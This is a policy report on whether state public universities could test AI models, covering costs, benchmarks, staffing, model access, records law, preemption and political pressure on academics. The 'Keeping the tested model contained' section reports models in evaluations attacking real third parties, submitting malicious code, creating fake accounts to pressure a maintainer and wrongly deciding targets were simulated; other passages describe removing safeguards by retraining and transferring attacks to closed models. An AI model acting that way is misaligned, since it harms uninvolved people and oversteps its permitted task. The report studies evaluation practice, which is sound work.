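### Example 2: what the human comparison costs

METR summarizes a model's ability with a time horizon, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. If that chance is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*)) for a task that takes a human time *t*, the horizon is the value of *t* at which log *t* = *a*/*b*.

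In METR's latest results, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. To test a model at that level against people, a laboratory might choose 50 tasks of 27 hours and have three people attempt each one at $100 an hour:

50 × 27 × 3 × $100 = $405,000.

The $405,000 buys 4,050 hours, or about two years of full-time work by one person. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that everybody finishes. If half the attempts failed after 27 hours and the laboratory wanted completion times from three successful attempts at each task, the cost would double to $810,000.

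The time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continued for a year, the tasks would have to be ten times as long, and the same comparison would cost about $4 million, which few laboratories of any kind could keep paying.

Human performance is also an uncertain benchmark. METR counts only successful attempts when it times people on a task, and has played down its data on their success rates because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks, according to the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* Another forum post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis,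 so the trend is much more reliable than the estimate for any one model.

A state could often skip the human comparison. An official who needs to know whether a model can break into a particular kind of water-treatment system does not need to know how many hours an expert would take. The comparison matters more for tracking the general rate of progress, which METR already publishes.

### What university teams have built

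University teams have often built AI tests on small budgets. SWE-bench, Princeton's 2023 test of software repair, contains 2,294 real problems from 12 software projects. The projects' programmers had already fixed these problems and written checks for the fixes, so the researchers didn't have to build each task by hand. The best model at the time solved about 2% of the problems.

SWE-bench was low-cost but had errors. OpenAI later had 93 software developers review part of it and kept only 500 problems for a cleaner version, because many of the others were vague or had unfair checks. METR has also reported that many solutions that pass the checks would not be good enough for the projects to accept.

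Stanford's HELM, from 2022, tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task because researchers had previously tested different models on different things. The team spent about $38,000 on access to commercial models and used about 19,500 hours on high-end chips for the others. The paper had 50 authors, so their labor would have cost far more than the computing if they had billed for it.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard did something similar for agents in 2025, testing nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs for about $40,000. Its 31 authors include professors at Princeton, Ohio State, Berkeley and the University of Illinois. The team skipped one combination because it would have cost about $20,000, which shows how small academic budgets can be. A state testing program could easily have paid that. The project used free credits from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tested.

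Public universities have been especially productive in computer security. Berkeley's CyberGym, released in 2025, tests whether AI agents can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. The best agent at first reproduced about 12% of them, and the agents also found 15 flaws that nobody had reported. Developers now publish their models' scores on CyberGym. The University of Illinois's CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit 40 severe flaws in web applications, and the best agents exploited up to 13%. These teams have some of the skills that frontier testing requires.

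Universities are also well placed to check other evaluators' methods. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He didn't need a large laboratory or a developer's permission. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

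Universities have a strong record of inventing and criticizing AI tests. There is less evidence about whether a university could run the same test every month for a state agency, which depends mostly on staff.

### Staff and pay

AISI is probably the best-staffed public evaluator of frontier models. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million ($88 million). METR, which is smaller, sought roughly $15 million for 2026, or about $5 million for each of three lines of work, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). The gift behind New York's center would provide $6 million a year for five years.

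In 2025, METR advertised salaries well above $200,000 for technical staff. The National Institutes of Health set a minimum salary of $62,232 that year for new postdoctoral researchers. A university can pay an experienced engineer much more than that, but it may have to create a new job category, and its other engineers will notice the difference in pay.

AISI's experience suggests that a public employer doesn't have to match the companies' pay to recruit technical staff. In 2025 it advertised technical salaries of about £65,000 to £145,000 ($87,000 to $193,000), which a determined American university could afford. People joined partly because they could work on unreleased models alongside many others doing the same. A new center with five engineers and no access to unreleased models would find it harder to recruit at the same pay.

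State universities' salaries look more competitive for the other two jobs, because a statistician who studies unemployment claims or a pharmacist who grades medical advice usually has no offer from an AI developer.

### Testing takes far less computing than training

Training the largest models requires computers that almost no university has. One Nvidia H100 chip, working at a realistic 40% of its top speed, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and would need about 69 million hours to reach the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer at the University of Bristol with 5,448 chips of similar speed, would take about a year and a half if it did nothing else.

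Testing requires a tiny fraction of this. The agents on the Princeton-led leaderboard used about 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations per token, so the whole project would take about 5 × 10²⁰ operations. That is 1/200,000 of the training threshold, and Isambard-AI could in theory perform them in about four minutes. Generating text uses chips much less efficiently than training, so an hour might be more realistic.

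A tester doesn't need its own chips to evaluate a closed model, because the developer runs the model and charges for its use. These charges can be high for long tasks, and they would be the main computing cost for a public laboratory that turned down free access.

A laboratory needs to own or rent chips to test open models, which anyone can download. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has enough memory to run DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and would cost about $24 an hour to rent at $3 per chip. Retraining an open model to see whether someone could remove its safeguards takes more computing power, but still far less than its developer used. A shared system such as New York's Empire AI could handle this work if testers don't have to wait weeks for their turn.

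### An easy test and a hard one

Before the November 2026 elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting logistics. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that 14% of the answers they gave in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

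Testing chatbots on election questions is about as easy as AI testing gets, because election offices publish the right answers and a student can check the chatbots' answers against them. If a university asked seven chatbots 100 questions three times each and spent five minutes checking each answer, the work would take 175 hours and cost about $6,000 at $35 an hour, plus subscriptions. With 100 questions, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points for a chatbot that was wrong a third of the time and 6 points for one that was wrong a tenth of the time, so the test would clearly show the difference between the two.

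Yet even this test led to a dispute about method. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to build their own products. The nonprofit replied that the web version gave comparable results. Anthropic's objection was reasonable in principle, because a company can give the public version extra instructions or search tools. The nonprofit was right to check the web version, but its study would have been stronger if that had been the main test. A university should test the version that residents use and record the date, account type and settings of each conversation. If a county has built its own voting assistant through the developer interface, the university should test that assistant too.

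*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is at the other extreme. It reports a trial that tested whether AI would help people with almost no laboratory experience do work resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Models do very well on written biology questions, but a person doing the laboratory work also has to keep cells alive and handle equipment properly.

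They recruited 153 people and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with the safety filters off. The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety laboratory, without instruction from the staff. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

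The result is less reassuring than it looks because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two new models also came out during the trial, and all the models in the paper were at least six months old when it appeared in February 2026.

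Participants attended for about 22,600 hours. At $20 an hour, their pay would have come to about $450,000, not counting the laboratory, materials and staff. Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts rather than a university, ran the trial, but it recruited at local universities and most of the participants were undergraduates. A large public university has teaching laboratories that may stand empty in the summer, when this trial took place, and committees that already review biological safety and research on people. It could host such a trial every year or two, but no institution could repeat one for every new model.

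### Keeping the tested model contained

Testing a frontier model can itself cause harm. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations that had nothing to do with the test.

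In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and reports that it caused no real-world harm.

AISI has its own security team and some of the most experienced testers in the world. A small university center might not have noticed the transfers until someone outside complained. University networks are designed to let thousands of people connect freely, so the center would need to build a separate system for this work. It would also need to restrict what the model can reach, log every action, and keep someone on duty at night who can shut down a run. These precautions require permanent staff, which a professor with three doctoral students can't provide.

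Instructing the model to behave is not enough. A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other companies showed similar results.

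A safer method is to simulate everything the tested model interacts with. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the computers and people, so the tested model's actions could not affect the real world. GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A university could adopt this method fairly cheaply because the software is public. A model may behave differently if it suspects a simulation, but Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model thinks nobody is real.

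### What academics get credit for

Academics get little credit for repeating old tests, and this has left gaps in what is known about agents. Before the Princeton-led leaderboard, researchers had built many tests for agents but had rarely used them to compare models fairly. They had used only two of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks to test four or more of its models with the same scaffold.

Routine testing is a heavy workload. According to its public log, METR measured more than 20 models between March 2025 and May 2026, but it had still not measured three notable recent releases. Few doctoral students could write a thesis about this kind of routine testing, and few supervisors should ask them to try.

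Students also leave, taking knowledge that nobody wrote down. A doctoral student may need two years to become good at elicitation and then graduate three years later. Senior people move too. Sayash Kapoor, who led the leaderboard project at Princeton, is about to become a professor at Berkeley. His move is good for a public university, but it shows how much a project can depend on one person.

Hiring replacements is slow. A faculty search often takes most of a year, and METR's time horizon would rise about eightfold in that time at its current pace. Staff positions are quicker to fill, but a public university may still have to classify the job, advertise it for a set period and get several approvals.

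A center can avoid most of these problems by employing permanent engineers and judging them on the quality and timeliness of their tests. Stanford has used paid research engineers to maintain HELM. The state would have to fund these positions for years at a time, since good engineers are unlikely to leave secure jobs for a one-year grant. Professors and students could then focus on designing new tests, which is what universities reward.

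### What universities could do now

Most large public universities already have the people and computers for procurement testing, but the state's records are scarcer. Suppose a labor department's fraud tool flags 6% of honest claimants who file in Spanish and 4% of those who file in English. By the same method as in the first example, a university would need about 1,860 honest claims in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. An ordinary server could process them in a day, but an investigator may need an hour or more per claim to establish whether it was honest. A large state could supply enough cases, while a small one might have to combine several years of records.

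Universities can also do consumer testing, which costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a round for questions with clear answers. The main risk is that the university will publish one good comparison and then lose interest. A state should pay for regular repeat tests, and should probably start with subjects where an official source settles the answer, such as voting or public benefits.

Very few universities could now run a complete frontier evaluation of the kind described above. Those that manage large federal laboratories come closest. A typical campus would need several years and several million dollars a year to build a team that could do it, and would compete with AISI, METR and the developers for the same few hundred people. It could contribute sooner by writing tasks in subjects where it has experts, checking other evaluators' statistics, or hosting a laboratory trial.

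## Access to models, confidentiality and state legal power

A university with the staff for a frontier evaluation still needs access to the model. The developer of a closed model decides what outsiders may see, which limits what any test can show. The table describes four levels of access, using the example of testing whether a model would help someone attack a water-treatment plant.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can establish |
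|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Ask questions as any customer would | Whether the product on sale refuses the requests the tester thought of |
| Interface with safeguards removed | Question the model without the filters and training that make it refuse | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Weights (the model's internal numbers) and full reasoning records | Search for weaknesses mathematically, retrain the model, read how it reached an answer | Whether it has hidden abilities or rare failures, and whether it suspected a test |
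| Company documents and staff | Read internal test results and training records, interview engineers | Whether the company's own evidence supports its public claims |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a serious audit requires more than asking a model questions and reading its answers. As with any red-teaming, finding no failures this way gives little evidence about the inputs that nobody tried. And if a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter.

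A tester who has a model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input will push the model toward a harmful answer, instead of guessing. She can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples, which may undo much of its safety training and reveal any harmful capabilities that remain. A university could do some of this work today without the developer's cooperation, by building attacks on an open model and then trying them on a closed one. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

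*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a good case for ordinary access. Questioning the model gives concrete evidence about the system people use, works on any kind of model and carries less risk of a leak. The paper calls this access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. The two papers are compatible because ordinary access is enough for most consumer testing, while frontier testers need the deeper levels to rule something out.

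Casper and colleagues found in early 2024 that outside audits of leading closed models had, as far as the public knew, involved questioning the model and reading limited documentation. Since then, a few evaluators have had much deeper access. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spend three weeks this year testing the system that monitors its internal agents, and they found weaknesses in it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

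### Testers without an invitation

A researcher with an ordinary account can break a company's rules by testing its product thoroughly. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the leading developers' terms of service prohibited much of this work, including attempts to bypass safeguards. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, though they withheld most details to protect the researchers. Longpre and colleagues also feared lawsuits under federal computer-crime and copyright law. Their evidence came largely from their own circle, so it shows that the problem existed but not how common it was.

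Companies have been asked for two promises. A legal safe harbor would commit a company not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws, which usually means keeping a flaw confidential for up to 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts from suspension and let researchers appeal if the company suspended one by mistake.

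Under this plan, a developer would give a university its own access keys, and the university would decide which researchers could use them and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's user data. The university's stake in OpenAI would make it an awkward choice to control access to OpenAI's models, but a state could choose another university.

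The protection has only partly improved. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic safety research after seeing a draft of the paper, though the researchers still found its scope ambiguous. Anthropic and OpenAI have since paid outsiders to find ways around their safeguards, but participants usually have to apply and accept confidentiality terms. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, mainly because it thought the obstacles to that research came from company terms and account bans. The Supreme Court had already narrowed the computer-crime law in *Van Buren* (2021), so breaking a website's terms is now a weak basis for a claim under that law.

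The remaining problem is therefore mostly a matter of contract law, which is state law. A legislature could void no-test clauses in the terms of ordinary accounts as well as in its universities' licenses. That would address the risk of lawsuits, but a company could still close an evaluator's account.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much a company can reveal when it chooses to. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. The staff time adds up to roughly half a year of one person's work, which many universities could afford, but they would find it much harder to gain Anthropic's trust.

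METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The best public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. According to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused it.

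The access also let METR compare the public and private versions of the same document. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

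So the public statement was arguably accurate but gave readers the wrong impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A university panel that read only the public report, as in the desk review suggested earlier, could not have discovered this.

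Readers of METR's assessment have a similar problem because Anthropic redacted intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast its algorithms were improving, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern. But outsiders can check little more than the benchmark trend, which is compatible with either almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling. Any university should insist on at least the right METR had to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence.

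Anthropic could also change the terms midway. It dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions might affect its future access. In an earlier exercise, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR offered companies a "silent exit option" because it needed good relations with them. If that let a company leave unannounced, as the name suggests, readers could not tell who had left or why.

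In a May review, METR (2026) nevertheless found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. Voluntary access can therefore produce candid work, but only on questions that a company agrees to let evaluators examine.

### Can a state demand access?

None of the three state frontier laws gives an agency, or a university acting for it, a general right to test a model before or after release. Illinois's yearly audit comes closest, but it does not have to include testing the model.

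A state attorney general who suspects a violation can usually subpoena documents and testimony, and could hire university experts to review them. Under Texas's 2025 AI law, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's training data, performance measures and known limitations after receiving a complaint. These powers apply after something has gone wrong. It is much less clear that a subpoena could force a developer to set up a version of its model without safeguards and let outsiders test it for a month.

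A right of access that began at release would not cover every model either. Most of the agents in July's attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI research model that the public had never used, as Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*.

A legislature could write a stronger law, for example by making access a condition of selling a model in the state, much as Nebraska did with tractors. The law would have to protect what the testers saw. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them. A federal appeals court struck that law down in 2002 as a taking of trade secrets without compensation. A law that kept the developer's material confidential and published only the findings would be easier to defend in court.

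States have more power as customers. A state can write a contract that requires a test account, notice before the vendor changes the model, access to logs and permission to publish results, and it can strike out any clause that forbids testing. But the company that sells a benefits chatbot has often built it on another developer's model and can't give anyone access to that model. A state also has to keep the conditions tied to what it is buying. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to regulate. A state that demanded to inspect every model a developer owns in return for one chatbot contract might face the same objection.

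States could also share what developers already send them. Narayan proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential safety reports to other states. The platform suits New York because the state's AI office is part of its financial regulator. A small state could then see reports that it has no legal power to demand. California's public-records law generally lets an agency share a record with another government agency that promises confidentiality, without losing the right to withhold it from the public. It is less certain that another state's university would count as a government agency, so the states should settle that in writing first. Shared reports would help a university ask better questions about a model, but would not give it access to the model.

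### Public-records law

Public records laws are a problem for public universities but mostly not for METR or private universities. Anyone, including a rival developer or a journalist, can request a public university's records, and the university must release them unless an exemption applies. The State University of New York is subject to the state's Freedom of Information Law, and the University of California is subject to the California Public Records Act.

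| Material | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's secrets | Exempts trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially harm the company's competitive position | Has no general exemption in the act itself; a university relies on the trade-secret privilege in evidence law, which fails if it would conceal fraud or cause injustice |
| Computer security | Covers agencies' systems and those of organizations that share information with them | Covers public agencies' own systems |
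| Dangerous details | Exempts records that could endanger a person's life or safety | Mostly leaves them to a general balancing test |
| Unfinished research | Has no general research exemption; protects internal opinions and drafts but not factual or statistical data | Has no general research exemption; an appeals court protected unpublished research in 2013 under the balancing test |
| Unused test questions | Exempts examination questions until their final use | Exempts questions for licensing, job and academic examinations |

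New York's rules on secrets and security suit an AI evaluator better. Its highest court applied the commercial exemption to a SUNY campus in a 1995 case, in which a bookseller wanted the list of textbooks that a competitor had obtained from professors. But the state's protection for drafts does not cover statistical data such as test scores, so someone might obtain a model's preliminary scores before the testers have removed the runs in which it cheated.

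California's balancing test allows a university to withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. In a 2013 case about a University of California study of egg production, the court accepted that early disclosure of researchers' communications would harm their work. The test is flexible enough to cover hazardous findings or a developer's unreleased model. That flexibility will worry a developer's lawyers, because they can't predict how a judge will weigh the two interests.

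The examination exemptions could matter a great deal, because a question set is useless once it leaks. New York's wording doesn't require the candidate to be human, though its drafters surely assumed the candidate would be.

A university can avoid some of these difficulties by never holding the developer's secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices, or run their tests through an interface that doesn't release the weights. But the auditors' notes might still be public records, and it would be harder for a second laboratory to check the work. A better solution would be a narrow statute that protects unreleased models, unused questions and hazardous details while keeping the final results, access agreement and funding sources public. California's SB 53 already exempts the incident reports and internal-risk summaries that developers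 send to the state from public records law, but it doesn't mention a university's own tests.

A public records exemption should not cover the whole testing center. Reporters learned about OpenAI's gift to Texas A&M from public records. Such records could also reveal that a developer had pressed a center to soften a report, while the emails of a private evaluator such as METR are not open to public records requests.

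### Hazardous findings on an open campus

METR (2026) reports that it protects confidential access by sorting information into six levels, giving each unreleased model an animal codename, and letting only the people evaluating that model see its output. Staff can reach its systems only from approved devices, and new employees practice deflecting awkward questions. Staff may not tell outsiders that they *lack* access to a model, because enough denials would reveal which models they can access.

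A university laboratory could copy the codenames and locked-down laptops, but the speech rules would be harder to adopt. METR asks staff not to make sweeping remarks about a developer's abilities outside official statements, and to base any comments only on public information. Many professors would see these rules as a limit on their academic freedom, and those who comment on AI in the press would have to choose between commenting and testing models.

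Federal export rules can also restrict the work of international staff. More than half of American computer science doctorates go to students on temporary visas, and showing certain controlled technology to a foreign citizen in an American laboratory counts as exporting it to that person's country. Universities mostly avoid these rules because fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish is exempt. The exemption doesn't cover controlled material that a developer supplies, however, and a laboratory can lose the exemption by accepting a developer's veto over publication. A short review to remove the developer's own secrets is normally allowed. The terms on publication in the contract may therefore affect whether international staff can work on the test.

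The rules for classified work are even stricter. Staff must have security clearances, which with rare exceptions only US citizens can get, and must work in approved facilities. Universities that do classified work usually keep it in a separate laboratory. The rules are strictest for nuclear weapons, because federal law treats design information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A team that got a model to describe a working design could end up with material it had no right to keep, so a state center should leave this subject to the federal government.

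A center has more options with biology and computer attacks. It could publish the result and the general method, and send the dangerous details only to the developer and the relevant federal agency. Before testing begins, it should decide who will judge which details are dangerous, because a developer that makes that judgment afterward may call any embarrassing finding dangerous to keep it from being published.

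### Preemption and federal control of access

Any state law that compelled access to models would face a challenge under federal preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. So far the federal government has mostly tried to override state AI laws without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes these attempts. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt some state laws, such as Colorado's, where they conflict with it.

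EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can do this alone. EPIC is right at least that an executive order can't repeal a state law, but the pressure may still lead states to weaken their laws. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled.

Congress could decide whether states may require AI developers to give universities access to their models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) describes the draft FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. A duty to admit university testers would probably fall under auditing. The bill exempts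 state procurement, so a state could still write access into its contracts. A university could also still test a public chatbot at its own expense, because doing so places no obligation on the developer.

The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Trahan now wants a federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in place. Her party, the Democrats, will control both chambers of the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the margins at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Senate majority is short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a floor would need some Republican support and probably Trump's signature. A state that passed an access law in 2027 would not know whether the law would last.

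The federal government may also have a say in who gets access to a new model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July CNBC report that the administration was approving which organizations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed. The approvals concerned the companies' partner programs, and it is unclear whether they would extend to a university that only wanted to test a model. If they did, New York's center could reach an agreement with Anthropic and still have to wait for federal approval.

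## Whether a state university can contradict its state

A testing center that takes no money from AI companies may still depend on the government that commissions its tests. In Florida, Texas and Iowa, employees of public universities ran into trouble between 2021 and 2023 over work or remarks that state officials disliked. None of them was testing AI, but an AI evaluator at a public university would answer to similar boards and administrators and depend on a similar budget.

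### How a state can influence its university

A state's most obvious means of influencing its universities is money. A legislature can cut one program without touching the rest of a university's budget, and it can attach conditions to funding. When New York put $25 million into Binghamton's AI center, the university had to agree to align its branding more closely with the state system, according to SUNY. That condition doesn't harm research, but others might.

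A state can also influence its universities through appointments. In many states the governor appoints most of the trustees, the trustees hire the president, and the president can replace the head of a center. In New York the governor is more directly involved. The center's interim directors are assembling its researchers "at the Governor's direction", according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The business journal CNYBJ reported that state representatives also sit on the board of Empire AI, which supplies the computers.

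States also want AI companies to invest. In January 2024, Governor Hochul set out to make New York a leader in both using and regulating AI, Route Fifty reported. If the center called a model unsafe while the state was trying to get the model's developer to build a new campus there, the center would annoy the officials working on that deal.

### Whom a finding embarrasses

A finding against a company often suits the state. Hochul presented the center as part of "holding big tech accountable", so if it found that a popular chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice, she could cite the finding.

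A finding against the state's own system is different, because the state chose the system, runs it and pays for the test. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and the state later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit. A university that had measured the error rate would have had evidence that helped the claimants. Their lawyers might have asked the professor who ran the test to testify, and the University of Florida tried to stop that kind of work.

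### Florida's expert witnesses

In 2021, voting-rights groups challenged a new Florida law that tightened the rules on absentee ballots and drop boxes. They asked three tenured political scientists at the University of Florida to be expert witnesses. The university had approved such work for years and praised it in performance reviews, but this time it refused permission. It told two of them that "litigation against the state is adverse to UF's interests", according to the *Preliminary Injunction* (2022) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida.

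After the New York Times reported the refusals, the university changed its explanation, saying it objected only to paid work against the state and that the professors could testify for free. But it had also turned down a pediatrics professor who offered to testify unpaid about children and masks. In November it approved all four requests, two months after a judge decided the mask case. The chair of the university's board, Mori Hosseini, still defended the refusals, saying the professors had used "state resources for their own personal gain" (Florida Politics' *Federal judge slaps down UF, compares school crackdown on professors to China*).

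In January 2022, Judge Mark Walker ordered the university to stop enforcing its policy on expert testimony against the state while the lawsuit continued. He noted that there was no evidence that any state official had told the university what to do. The professors argued that the university had acted on what it thought officials wanted. Its president had warned the faculty senate the previous September that criticizing the state's pandemic response would damage the university's relationship with the government. If the professors were right, a rule that only forbids politicians from interfering with an AI center would miss much of the problem.

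The professors got the policy they wanted. WUFT's *UF professors say high-profile lawsuit now 'moot'* (2022) reports that since October 2022 the university may not consider the viewpoint or content of an employee's speech when deciding whether there is a conflict of interest, and must answer requests to testify within 30 days. The university maintained that the case had been moot from the start.

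Walker awarded their lawyers $372,219 in fees, but an appeals court threw out the award, as WFTV's *Federal appeals court reverses ruling on University of Florida's legal fees* reports. The Supreme Court had ruled in another case that plaintiffs who win only a preliminary injunction can't collect fees if the case then becomes moot. A university can therefore fight for a year, change its policy before a final judgment and avoid paying the other side's lawyers, so an evaluator without savings may find it hard to hire a lawyer.

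### A lecture in Texas

On March 7, 2023, Joy Alonzo, a Texas A&M pharmacy professor and opioid expert, lectured to medical students at another public university, in Galveston. The state's land commissioner, whose daughter was in the class, told Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick that Alonzo had criticized him. Patrick called Texas A&M's chancellor, John Sharp, and by the end of the day A&M had put her on paid leave. Sharp texted Patrick that the leave was "pending investigation re firing her", according to The Texas Tribune (2023).

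It is still unclear what Alonzo said. One student recalled her saying that Patrick's office had opposed policies that could have prevented overdose deaths. Alonzo said that people had taken her remarks out of context. A&M called Sharp's text a "typical update" to an elected official, and said it would have been irresponsible not to investigate after the Galveston university had publicly censured Alonzo. Two weeks later A&M ended her leave after failing to confirm any wrongdoing. Her dean advised her to be "mindful of how you present your views". Alonzo said through A&M's spokesman that she had no complaint about how the university had handled the matter.

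A&M's explanation is less convincing because it declined to tell the Tribune which policy she might have broken. At the time, Texas universities, including A&M, were asking lawmakers for a share of a large budget surplus. The day after the lecture, the co-chair of A&M's opioid task force wrote to a university vice president about "the need to tread lightly". A&M also evaluates one of Texas's Medicaid programs, and its evaluators could easily have concluded that they should tread lightly too.

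### River sensors in Iowa

Chris Jones, a research engineer at the University of Iowa, coordinated about 70 sensors that measured nitrate in the state's rivers. On a university blog, he blamed agriculture for much of the pollution. The sensors also provided a check on state policy, because Iowa had promised to cut the nitrogen in its rivers by 45% through voluntary measures by farmers. *Iowa Cuts Water Quality Testing Data* (Clayton, 2023) reports an environmental group's claim that the sensors showed nitrogen losses rising.

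Jones alleged that two Republican senators had shown a university lobbyist printouts of his blog posts and linked them to the university's requests for money (Strong, 2023, *University of Iowa researcher says senators sought to silence him*). He had heard about the meeting secondhand, from a superior. One post mentioned a cattle feedlot run by the son-in-law of one of the senators, Dan Zumbach, and two of the sensors were near it. Zumbach denied that anyone had threatened the university's funding over a blog. Jones stopped blogging and retired at least a year earlier than he had planned. In early 2026 he was running for state office (The New Lede, 2026, *Time to change*).

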